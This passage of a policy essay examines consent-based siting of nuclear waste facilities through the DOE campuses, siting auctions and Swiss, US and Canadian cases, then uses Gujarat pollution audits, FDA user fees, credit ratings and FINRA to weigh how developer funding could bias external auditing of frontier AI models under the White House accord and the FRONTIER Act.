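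The Department of Energy received 28 applications from 26 states, according to *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026) described Republican politicians competing for waste that their predecessors had avoided for decades. But most states apparently wanted the factories rather than the waste. *Multiple states respond to DOE's nuclear lifecycle hub inquiry* (Rorie, 2026) reported that in April only a handful of the states that replied had shown an interest in managing waste.

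Several states later dropped out or hesitated. West Virginia signed a preliminary agreement in September and withdrew on September 30. Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that the state had offered a quarry near Harpers Ferry with links to the Civil War as one of its sites, and that residents learned of this only after the state had submitted it. Idaho's governor, Brad Little, said that disposing of spent fuel above the state's main aquifer was "a nonstarter". Corbin's *In nuke campus talks, Idaho gov says protecting aquiver is ‘nonnegotiable’* reports that he also stressed that nothing he had signed obliged Idaho to take waste.

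On 1 December the department announced that it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. Louisiana and Idaho, which had signed preliminary agreements in July, were not on the list. A spokeswoman for Idaho's governor said the state was still in talks, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

Utah is the best evidence that the package has changed minds. Its government fought the private storage site that power companies licensed there in 2006. Now its application includes both interim storage and a permanent repository, and legislators are drafting bills to exempt the campus from the state's restrictions on high-level waste, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026). The package may not be the only reason. Demand for electricity has grown quickly, and all five governors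 who signed in July belong to the president's party.

Tennessee shows how a package can add opponents. WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026) reports that the state is considering five counties on and around the Cumberland Plateau for a nuclear lifecycle campus, and that commissioners in three of them (Rhea, Clay and Morgan) voted against it in the autumn. In the 1980s, local governments in Oak Ridge were willing but the state was opposed. StateImpact Oklahoma's *Hurdles remain in Oklahoma's path to nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) reports that at least six Oklahoma cities have expressed interest, but Native American and environmental groups have spoken out against the project.

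Each plant in the package can also bring its own opponents. Scott Roecker, a former nuclear security official who now advises a pro-nuclear group, told AP that combining the facilities was a good way to get a community's consent, but that reprocessing should be left out because of its cost and security risks. The department nevertheless lists reprocessing and waste disposal among the functions a campus must support, while reactors and data centres are optional. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled this kind of requirement between countries and found that insisting on a package can help cooperation, make no difference, or break up an agreement that would otherwise have held.

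The main weakness is that the department promises little. In the invented example the government pays for the laboratory, but here the department expects states and private companies to finance the campuses, and wants hosts to share financial responsibility for long-term waste management. Projects can apply for federal loan guarantees, but the request does not commit the department to any specific help. According to StateImpact Oklahoma's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026), Oklahoma's campus would be built with private money, and the waste would be buried in boreholes drilled by the company Deep Isolation.

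A state therefore has to judge for itself how likely the investment is. The department expects a campus to create nearly 25,000 jobs, equal to almost a third of the American nuclear industry's current workforce. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Straight Arrow that the programme plays down its real purpose of finding somewhere to put the waste.

The success of a package deal depends heavily on which parts arrive first. A repository takes decades, so factories could be running long before any waste goes underground, and a state that changed its mind could still refuse the waste. A concrete pad for interim storage in dry casks, by contrast, could be ready within a few years, possibly before any private investor had committed to a reactor or a fuel plant. The host state would then have the same worry Tennessee had in 1985, with the added risk that the promised industry might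 never come. It could protect itself by capping the spent fuel it accepts until specified plants are operating, a condition that investors and the department could work to meet themselves.

None of the three states can complete the bargain with the department alone. According to KPCW, Energy Secretary Chris Wright acknowledged in November that Congress would first have to approve a new disposal site. Yucca Mountain is still the only site named in the law.

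## Finding a host

Most of a repository's danger stays near the site, so a town can agree that the country needs one and still try to have it built elsewhere. This opposition often succeeds. Massachusetts had a law designed to reward host towns, but all six attempts to site a hazardous waste plant under it between 1981 and 1990 failed (Minehart and Neeman, 2002, *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities*).

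### Letting towns name their price

Economists have proposed an auction in which each town names the payment it would need to accept the facility. The town with the lowest bid becomes the host, and the others pay it. If the bids are honest, the facility goes where it does the least harm.

Suppose towns A, B and C produce equal amounts of waste and need one disposal site. Having the site at home rather than in another town would cost A $10 million, B $14 million and C $20 million (all amounts in this example are invented). A should be the host because its cost is the lowest.

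*The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick, 1985) describes a rule under which the host receives its bid. Each other town pays its bid divided by the number of towns minus one, which is two here. If the towns bid honestly, A receives 10, B pays 7 and C pays 10. That leaves a surplus of 7, which the organisers can't return to the towns without changing their incentives.

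The rule penalises a losing town for bidding too high. If C claimed a cost of 30, it would pay 15 instead of 10. But A can profit by overbidding if it knows what the others will bid. It could ask for 13.99, still win and make a profit of 3.99. If A misjudged the other bids and asked for 15, B would host and A would pay 7.50.

A cautious town that knows nothing about the others can choose the bid that leaves it equally well off whether it hosts or not. With three towns, that bid is two-thirds of its true cost. Town A, whose true cost is 10, would bid 6.67. It would lose 3.33 whether it hosted for less than its cost or paid half its bid to another host. The same group developed the rule further in *A compensation mechanism for siting noxious facilities* (1987).

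In *Voluntary Auctions for Noxious Facilities*, O'Sullivan (1993) studied a different rule for two towns, in which the host receives the other town's bid. No money is left over, because one town's payment is the other's compensation. Each town still has a reason to bid below its true cost, since it pays its own bid if it loses. An approximation in O'Sullivan's calculation could make two low-cost towns bid negative amounts, so that the host paid the other town. Jean-Marie, Marchetti and Tidball (2004) corrected this in *Low-bid Auction Versus High-bid Auction For Siting Noxious Facilities*. They found that if each town knows only that the other's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, its best bid is a third of its own cost. The town with the lower cost still hosts, and both towns expect to do better than when the host receives its own bid.

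Minehart and Neeman's rule works for any number of towns. The lowest bidder hosts, and all the towns, including the host, split the second-lowest bid in proportion to the waste they produce. If the towns bid honestly, the second-lowest bid is 14 and each town's share is 4.67, so A, the host, receives 9.33 from the other two.

| Rule and bids | A receives | B pays | C pays | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
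| Host gets its own bid, honest bids | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Host gets its own bid, cautious bids | 6.67 | 4.67 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| All share the second-lowest bid, honest bids | 9.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |

Under the last rule, A ends up 0.67 short of its cost, but it would lose at least 4.67 if another town hosted. A gains nothing by overbidding. A bid of 13 would leave the price at 14, and a bid of 15 would make B the host and cost A 5.

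B, however, can gain by bidding too low. If it bid 10.01, the price would fall and B would pay 3.34 instead of 4.67. But B does not know A's bid, and if it bid 9, it would become the host and receive 6.67 for a burden that costs it 14. Minehart and Neeman argue that this risk keeps bids close to towns' true costs, and that underbidding gains a town little when there are many towns.

These auctions depend on strong assumptions. Kunreuther and colleagues assume that the harm stops at the host's boundary, so neighbouring towns have no reason to object. Minehart and Neeman assume that a town which stays out of the auction can't use the facility, though they concede that this may be impossible to enforce.

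Poor towns may also bid low because they need the money, and end up with most of the hazardous sites. The National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986) suggests leaving out areas that already have many such facilities, or combining the auction with a lottery. In the lottery version, every town makes a first bid, and then one town is drawn at random. The others see its bid and can take the facility by asking for less. A poor town can make a low first bid to keep its payment small, and refuse to go lower if another town is drawn. With three towns, though, it has a one-in-three chance of being drawn and held to that low bid.

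### Tests in the laboratory

Researchers in Singapore tested four such auctions with participants, who were assigned an invented cost in each round and bid for compensation. In two of the auctions the losers had to pay, as Kunreuther and colleagues had proposed, to discourage exaggerated bids. In the two auctions without these payments, however, bids were more honest and the facility went to a low-cost bidder more often. One participant, frustrated by a run of high costs, asked for exactly ten times the true cost.

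*Allocation, externalities, and the fair division approach* (Weiland, 2008) tested a related case, in which a plant earns money for its host and harms the neighbours. Most participants misreported their values to gain an advantage, but this reduced efficiency only slightly. The best results came from a simple auction in which participants named a single figure and the winner's own bid set the payments. In more elaborate versions, participants reported profit and harm separately, or the second-highest bid set the payments.

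Both experiments suggest that an auction can find a suitable host without perfectly honest bids, and that elaborate rules to encourage honesty may not be worth the trouble. But the participants were bidding over sums on a screen, so the experiments couldn't test whether people would put a price on living near nuclear waste at all.

### The Swiss survey

In 1993 the Swiss waste agency Nagra and its partners wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste at Wellenberg, a mountain in Wolfenschiessen. The municipality, in the small canton of Nidwalden, had about 2,000 residents. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents, and 50.8% said they would accept the repository.

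The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community. The amount varied from about $2,200 to $6,500 a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made little difference. The interviewers made a higher offer to those who refused, and only one of them changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) describes a second survey, of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

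Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called this motivation crowding-out. On their account, some residents had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, since the waste had to go somewhere. Once they were offered money, they saw the decision as a sale and thought the price was too low. If this is right, an auction could destroy some of the goodwill it depends on.

Another explanation is that people took the money as a sign of danger. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked for this and found that few respondents linked the size of the payment to the risk, although people do not always know what influenced them. Residents might also have refused in the hope of a better offer. Only one resident accepted in the next round, which fits poorly with this explanation, but some may have been holding out for even more.

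The survey's design is a bigger problem. Everyone answered first without an offer of money and then with one, so the results don't fully separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being asked twice. Randomly assigning people to different offers avoids this.

Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, did so in Germany with a hypothetical vote on a new power line nearby. Support fell from 66.8% without payment to 62.0% when each household was offered €100 a year, and to 61.4% at €250. At €500 it was 64.4%, too close to the original figure to show a clear effect. Payments to the municipality made no clear difference at any level. Simora analysed 6,568 answers, so the fall is probably real. However, it is only about a fifth as large as the one in Wolfenschiessen, and power lines are much less frightening than nuclear waste.

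By contrast, a randomised experiment on nuclear waste by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if it meant having a repository nearby, and that economic incentives reduced this reluctance. In Nevada, however, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 residents for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* and found that an offer of annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to Yucca Mountain. Residents' views depended more on the risk to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy.

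The effect of compensation seems to depend on the type of facility. *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities* (Kunreuther and Easterling, 1996) concluded that compensation can win acceptance for landfills and prisons but has serious limits for more frightening facilities. Together, these studies give good reason to doubt that money alone will persuade a town to take nuclear waste, but much less reason to expect that an offer will halve support.

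### What the Swiss voters did

Wolfenschiessen later received a real offer. Under an agreement signed in 1994, the municipality would get 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, according to the politics yearbook Année politique suisse. The canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same amount. With this compensation on offer, 63% of voters in Wolfenschiessen agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. That was well above even the 50.8% who had said yes in the survey when no money was offered.

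The vote does not disprove crowding-out. The survey offered each person cash, which can feel like a bribe, while the real money would go to the municipal budget. Residents had also had another year to think about the project, and voters are not the same group as survey respondents.

The project failed because it also needed the canton's approval. In June 1995 the canton's voters refused the mining concession, with 52.5% against. Nagra's side returned with a smaller plan for a test tunnel, but the canton rejected that too in 2002, with 57.5% against. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Wolfenschiessen again voted in favour.

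The payment to the municipality came to roughly 1,750 francs a year per resident. The canton had about 28,000 eligible voters, so the free electricity was worth about 125 francs a year to each. The auction theory's assumption that harm stops at the town boundary is weak because most of these voters would have lived near the repository and received little for it.

After the second defeat, Nagra's president, Hans Issler, asked parliament to remove the cantons' veto, according to Swissinfo. Parliament eventually did. When Nidwalden voted again in 2011, nearly 80% opposed a repository at Wellenberg, but the result was no longer binding (World Nuclear News, *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*). Nagra has since chosen a site north of Zurich, mainly for its geology, and applied for a licence in 2024. Swiss voters do not seem to object to compensation in principle. In a 2023 survey, 71% accepted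 a reward for the host region as long as it was not excessive (gfs.bern, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*).

### America's low-level waste compacts

The United States tried to get groups of states to share disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, which includes contaminated clothing, tools and filters from power plants, hospitals and laboratories. By 1979 only South Carolina, Washington and Nevada had sites that accepted this waste, and their governors were tired of taking the whole country's. In 1980 Congress made each state responsible for its own waste. States could form a group, called a compact, to share one site and refuse waste from outside the group.

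No compact had opened a new site by the first deadline, in 1986. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 1992, but let the three host states add a surcharge to waste from elsewhere. The surcharge began at $10 per cubic foot and rose to $40 by 1990. States that met deadlines for finding a site got some of the money back, and those that missed them faced penalties. The Radioactive Exchange (1987), a trade newsletter, reported that Texas, which was starting its third search, expected to pay up to $35 million in penalties by 1993.

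Any state that still had no solution by 1996 would also have to take ownership of its producers' waste and accept liability for it. New York sued, and in 1992 the Supreme Court struck down this rule, the strongest of the penalties, but left the surcharges in place. The court held that Congress may offer states money, or let other states refuse their waste, but may not order a state to take over the waste or regulate it as Congress directs.

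Many states had joined compacts largely to protect themselves. In 1987 California agreed to host a site for Arizona and the Dakotas for the first thirty years, after which the state producing the next largest amount of waste would take over. California would have a majority on the compact's governing body and could add its own charges. A legislative aide who had worked on the deal told The Radioactive Exchange that its purpose was "to protect us from being the national host site", and asked why the country needed 11 regional sites. California licensed a site in the Mojave Desert, but the federal government never transferred the land and the project failed.

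The aide had a point about the number of sites. Each would have had its own fixed costs, and the volume of waste was falling as producers learned to compress it. In Washington, volumes had dropped by more than 30% by 1987, and the fees no longer covered the state's monitoring programme.

A compact of five states selected Nebraska as host in 1987, and a contractor chose a site in rural Boyd County. The state refused a licence in 1998. The other members sued, along with the power companies that had paid for the work, and a federal judge found that Nebraska had acted in bad faith. In 2004 the state agreed to pay $141 million, so the compact got most of its money back but still had no site.

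Texas is the only state to have opened a new site under the compact system. Maine and Vermont each agreed to pay Texas $25 million, plus $2.5 million for the host county, to take their waste. Congress approved the arrangement in 1998, but a month later Texas regulators rejected the proposed site near the Mexican border. Maine, whose only nuclear plant had closed, left the compact without paying its share, while Vermont stayed and paid. Waste Control Specialists opened a site in 2012 in Andrews County, where local leaders wanted the business, although voters there had approved a public loan for the project by only three votes.

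The Texas compact was close to what the auction theorists had in mind, since small users paid a willing host. But the parties negotiated the price rather than setting it by auction, and the promise of money was not enough to secure a site, which also required a company with land in a county willing to accept the waste.

### The Nuclear Waste Negotiator

Congress also sought volunteers to host spent fuel. In 1987 it created the Office of the Nuclear Waste Negotiator, whose head could offer a state or Native American tribe almost any reasonable terms to host a repository or storage facility. Interested communities could get $100,000 to study the idea, with larger grants for those that continued.

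Several counties and tribes came forward. Voters in Grant County, North Dakota, removed the commissioners who had applied for a grant. The governor of Wyoming stopped Fremont County's application in 1992, saying he did not trust the federal government to keep its promises. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Monitored Retrievable Storage (MRS)*, no host state supported any of the interested communities. The office closed in 1995 without an agreement.

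One of the tribes, the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes in Utah, later signed a lease with the power companies for their private store, which the state then opposed. As in Nidwalden, and in Tennessee a few years earlier, the people closest to the site were more willing to host a facility than the larger government around them.

Consent-based siting returned after the Blue Ribbon Commission recommended it in 2012. A developer works only with communities that choose to take part, negotiates the terms with them and lets them withdraw until late in the process. In 2023 the Department of Energy gave about $26 million to 13 groups of universities, companies and non-profits to discuss storage with communities, but it was not yet asking anyone to volunteer. For the campuses it is now planning, the states applied first and some of the opposition has come from counties, the reverse of the Negotiator's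 problem.

### Canada's willing hosts

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 areas showed interest. NWMO paid for them to hire their own advisers and study the project, and a community could withdraw until it signed a final agreement. Over the next decade, NWMO narrowed the list by geology and local support. Communities that had completed the early studies received C$400,000 for local projects, even if NWMO then dropped them.

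By 2020 two areas in Ontario were left. In the north-west, the candidates were the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, each of which had to agree separately. In the south, they were the municipality of South Bruce and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. In 2024, 77% of Ignace residents polled were in favour, and the town council accepted. In South Bruce's referendum in October, 51.2% voted yes. Wabigoon Lake voted in November to continue, and ten days later NWMO chose the north-western site. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not yet voted.

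Ignace's agreement is worth about $170 million over 80 years. South Bruce would have received about $418 million over a longer period, but its vote was narrower. South Bruce is also richer farming country and had an organised opposition, so the difference in votes doesn't show that the larger offer reduced support.

The chosen site still has to pass a federal impact assessment and get a licence, and Wabigoon Lake has insisted on an assessment of its own. NWMO does not expect to open the repository before the early 2040s. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, has gone to court, arguing that the site is on its traditional land and that NWMO should have sought its consent too. Canada recognised more than one host from the start, but it may still have recognised too few.

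Britain uses a similar process, with a right to withdraw and payments of up to £1 million a year to communities that take part. Lincolnshire County Council withdrew in June 2025, after the developer moved its proposed surface site from an old gas terminal to farmland. The remaining candidates were in Cumbria, near the Sellafield nuclear complex. An earlier attempt had ended there in 2013, when two district councils voted to continue but the county council above them refused.

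### What separates success from failure

| Place | Local community | Larger government | Nuclear plant nearby | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland | For | Canton against | No | Abandoned |
| Boyd County, Nebraska | Divided | State against | No | Abandoned |
| Fremont County, Wyoming | Leaders interested | State against | No | Abandoned |
| Andrews County, Texas | Narrowly for | State for | No | Open since 2012 |
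| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake, Canada | For | No veto used | No | Chosen in 2024 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | For | Government for | Yes | Under construction |

In these cases, the outcome matches the position of the state or canton more closely than any other factor. A town's willingness is not enough if the surrounding state or canton can veto the facility and has little to gain from it. Switzerland solved this by abolishing the veto. The alternative is to treat the state or canton as a second host from the beginning, with its own negotiations and share of the benefits.

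Existing nuclear jobs probably make a town more willing to host a repository. People who work at a plant know the industry, and their town already lives with the waste. In the 1990s two towns in northern Sweden without nuclear plants voted against further studies for a repository, after which the waste company SKB concentrated on places that had them. But Ignace, which had lost its mines and needed jobs, has no nuclear industry, and the South Bruce vote was close even though one of the world's largest nuclear plants is less than an hour away.

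A right to withdraw makes it safer for a town to start talks, even though it may seem to help opponents. A mayor who can end the process later does not have to decide about a repository at the first meeting. The right is worth less if the developer can ignore it, so it depends on trust, and there was very little trust in Nevada and Wyoming. It also means that the developer can spend years on a site and then lose it, as happened in Lincolnshire.

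Money seems to cause the least trouble when it comes after the argument about safety and is clearly connected to the project. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a 1970s dispute over a coal-fired power plant in Wyoming, in which environmental groups rejected $15 million because it looked like a bribe. After five years of negotiation, they settled for $7.5 million in a trust to protect the river habitat of whooping cranes and other birds. Minehart and Neeman cite a survey of Massachusetts towns in which safety inspections and groundwater protection reduced opposition more than cash or jobs did.

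Sweden went further and separated most of the money from the choice of site. In 2009 the last two candidates for the repository were Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both had nuclear plants. SKB and its owners agreed with the two towns to provide development projects worth up to 2 billion kronor, with a quarter going to the winner and three-quarters to the loser. The winner would also get the jobs. In an auction the losers pay the host, but here the loser was to get the larger share, so neither town had to accept the repository to receive compensation.

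It is hard to credit any of these features with a success, because communities that volunteer select themselves. The 22 places that came forward in Canada had leaders who were already curious, and 14 years later one pair was both suitable and willing. The 77% result in Ignace is therefore weak evidence of how a typical Canadian town would vote, or of what a government could achieve by offering the same terms to a place it had chosen itself. This may not matter for a single repository, since the country needs only one host. It matters much more if the rock limits the choice to a few places, as it did in Switzerland, because there may be no volunteer among them.

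## Whether the payer can bend the results

A facility that tests AI models may be funded by the companies whose models it tests. A bad result can delay a product worth billions of dollars, so a developer that pays for the testing has a reason to want a better result and a way to press for one. By contrast, the owners of a radioactive waste repository may argue about its cost and location, but who pays doesn't change how radioactive the waste is.

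### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the payer can bend the results comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

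Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules differed in four ways:

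- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

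Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their numbers. For soot and dust, auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, most of them just below it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over the limit.

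Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in auditors' incentives.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70%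 of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, and auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate even at plants that still hired them directly. These are only clues, because the researchers did not randomise either of them. The researchers also suspect that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

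The researchers raised the central pool themselves, and the plants under the new rules paid their auditors nothing, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the examined companies, such as the proposed AI Assessment Fund. Gujarat came closer to that in 2015, when it extended the reform to the whole state. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no new measurements of accuracy under that version.

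### Drug companies and their deadlines

American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. A full application now costs more than $4 million, and the company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides. In return, the agency agreed to finish most reviews by set deadlines, and it used the money to hire reviewers. The typical time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to GAO.

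Faster reviews helped patients as well as companies. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at 56,000 years at most.

However, the deadlines seem to have made some decisions worse. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were several times more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed some of the data, but a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and others found a similar pattern.

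This evidence is more about deadlines than payment. Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency that taxpayers fund, and reviewers there might rush too. But the deadlines came with the fees because companies wanted something in return for paying. An AI tester that had to finish within the 30 days Hassabis proposed would face similar pressure, even if no developer asked it to change a result.

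The fees also influenced what the agency worked on. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale. It therefore had more money for reviewing new drugs, which companies wanted done quickly, than for monitoring that might have embarrassed them later.

Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated the terms with industry. The current arrangement ends in September 2027 and the agency must send Congress its recommendations by mid-January 2027, so much of the renewal work fell in 2026. Fees pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, and losing them would mean mass lay-offs. Each renewal therefore gives the industry an opportunity to ask for changes. A permanent levy would not give developers the same opportunity, but it would be harder to correct if Congress designed it badly.

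Drug companies lack the power that plants had under Gujarat's old rules. They cannot take an application to a more lenient agency, because the FDA is the only one they can apply to.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Companies and banks that sell bonds pay a rating agency to judge how likely the bonds are to default. They can ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most favourable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities built from home loans. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

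Payment was only one cause. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and many investors who had no fees at stake made the same mistake. The agencies had also been charging ordinary companies for ratings since the 1970s, and those ratings had a much better record.

One difference is that ordinary bonds came from thousands of companies, whereas a fairly small number of banks assembled the mortgage securities, and each brought the rating agencies a lot of repeat business. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market in this respect, because an evaluator with five possible clients can't easily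 afford to lose one.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors. The final law required only a study of the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. After the crisis, Congress restricted the other services that rating agencies could sell to the companies they rated, but those companies still chose and paid the agencies.

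### FINRA and its predecessor

Hassabis's standards body is modelled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA, so they can't avoid a strict inspector by hiring another. FINRA also needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and people from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

This majority came out of a scandal. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which earned the dealers more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to police them. The predecessor then agreed to give outsiders a majority.

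The SEC had been supervising the predecessor all along, but it was two academics who exposed the problem, using public price data. This is a good argument for publishing AI test results in enough detail for outsiders to check them. The new board's achievements are harder to judge, because the predecessor also separated its regulatory arm from the stock market at about the same time.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) mentions a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the board's public members develop conflicts of interest of their own and its priorities shift. Two of the paper's three authors are former senior AI officials in the US government. Frontier AI could be especially prone to this drift, since many of the people who understand the technology have worked for a developer, own shares in one or might want a job there. The PCAOB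 separates payer from subject more than FINRA does, because listed companies provide most of its money and it inspects their auditors.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are the six signatories of the White House accord, which sets a deadline of 31 December for hiring an external auditor. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

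By the end of December each company also has to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls, but it has until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work before the company had finished writing the standards. In Gujarat, by contrast, even plants that chose their own auditors had to meet pollution limits set by the government.

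The accord has the advantage of speed, since companies can sign contracts in weeks while a law might take years. An auditor with a reputation to protect may also refuse to approve poor work. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's old market, but that was not enough to keep auditors there honest. The US administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

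### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require outside examination, with two levels of scrutiny depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

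A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the plan and its safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before the government saw it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

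The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill explicitly bans tying pay to results only for the yearly compliance auditor, and it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations could ban such payments to verifiers too, but a verifier on a fixed fee would still have a reason to please the developer, which could decline to renew its contract. The bill does not require random assignment or a central pool, and it does not limit how long a verifier can stay with one developer.

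Its main safeguard is the licence. The department would have to revoke it if a verifier lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. In the second case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Losing a licence would normally cost a verifier more than losing one client, so the threat of revocation could be a powerful incentive.

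Gujarat's old rules also required auditors to be qualified, made them renew their certificates every two years and barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. False reporting was still widespread, because hardly anyone was checking the readings.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, and GAO would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of repeat assessments or require a different verifier to carry them out. In Gujarat, by contrast, a separate institution repeated one reading in five.

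Some parts of the job would also be harder to recheck. Under the bill, a verifier has to judge whether a company has taken enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could easily disagree about that, while two instruments in the same chimney should give nearly the same reading. Narrower tests, such as measuring how often a model breaks into a test network, are much easier to repeat. They may even be easier to repeat than pollution readings, because an evaluator can use an identical copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

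Another provision would protect verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Injured people, or the families of those killed, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since a single judgment could bankrupt them. But the protection removes one of the usual penalties for carelessness, which makes the licence even more important.

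Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could encourage better testing methods. But in Gujarat, auditors competed for the plants' business, and the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. Competition is likely to help only if verifiers fear losing their licences more than losing clients.

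In September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November, as Saxena reported. Democrats will take control of the House in January, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to chair the committee. If Congress has not passed the bill by then, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

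### Industry money for instruments, public money for standards

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work so that industry money pays only for the parts where it can do least harm. They separate three functions:

- Writing the standards that define what counts as safe and properly tested. No AI company's money should have any influence here.
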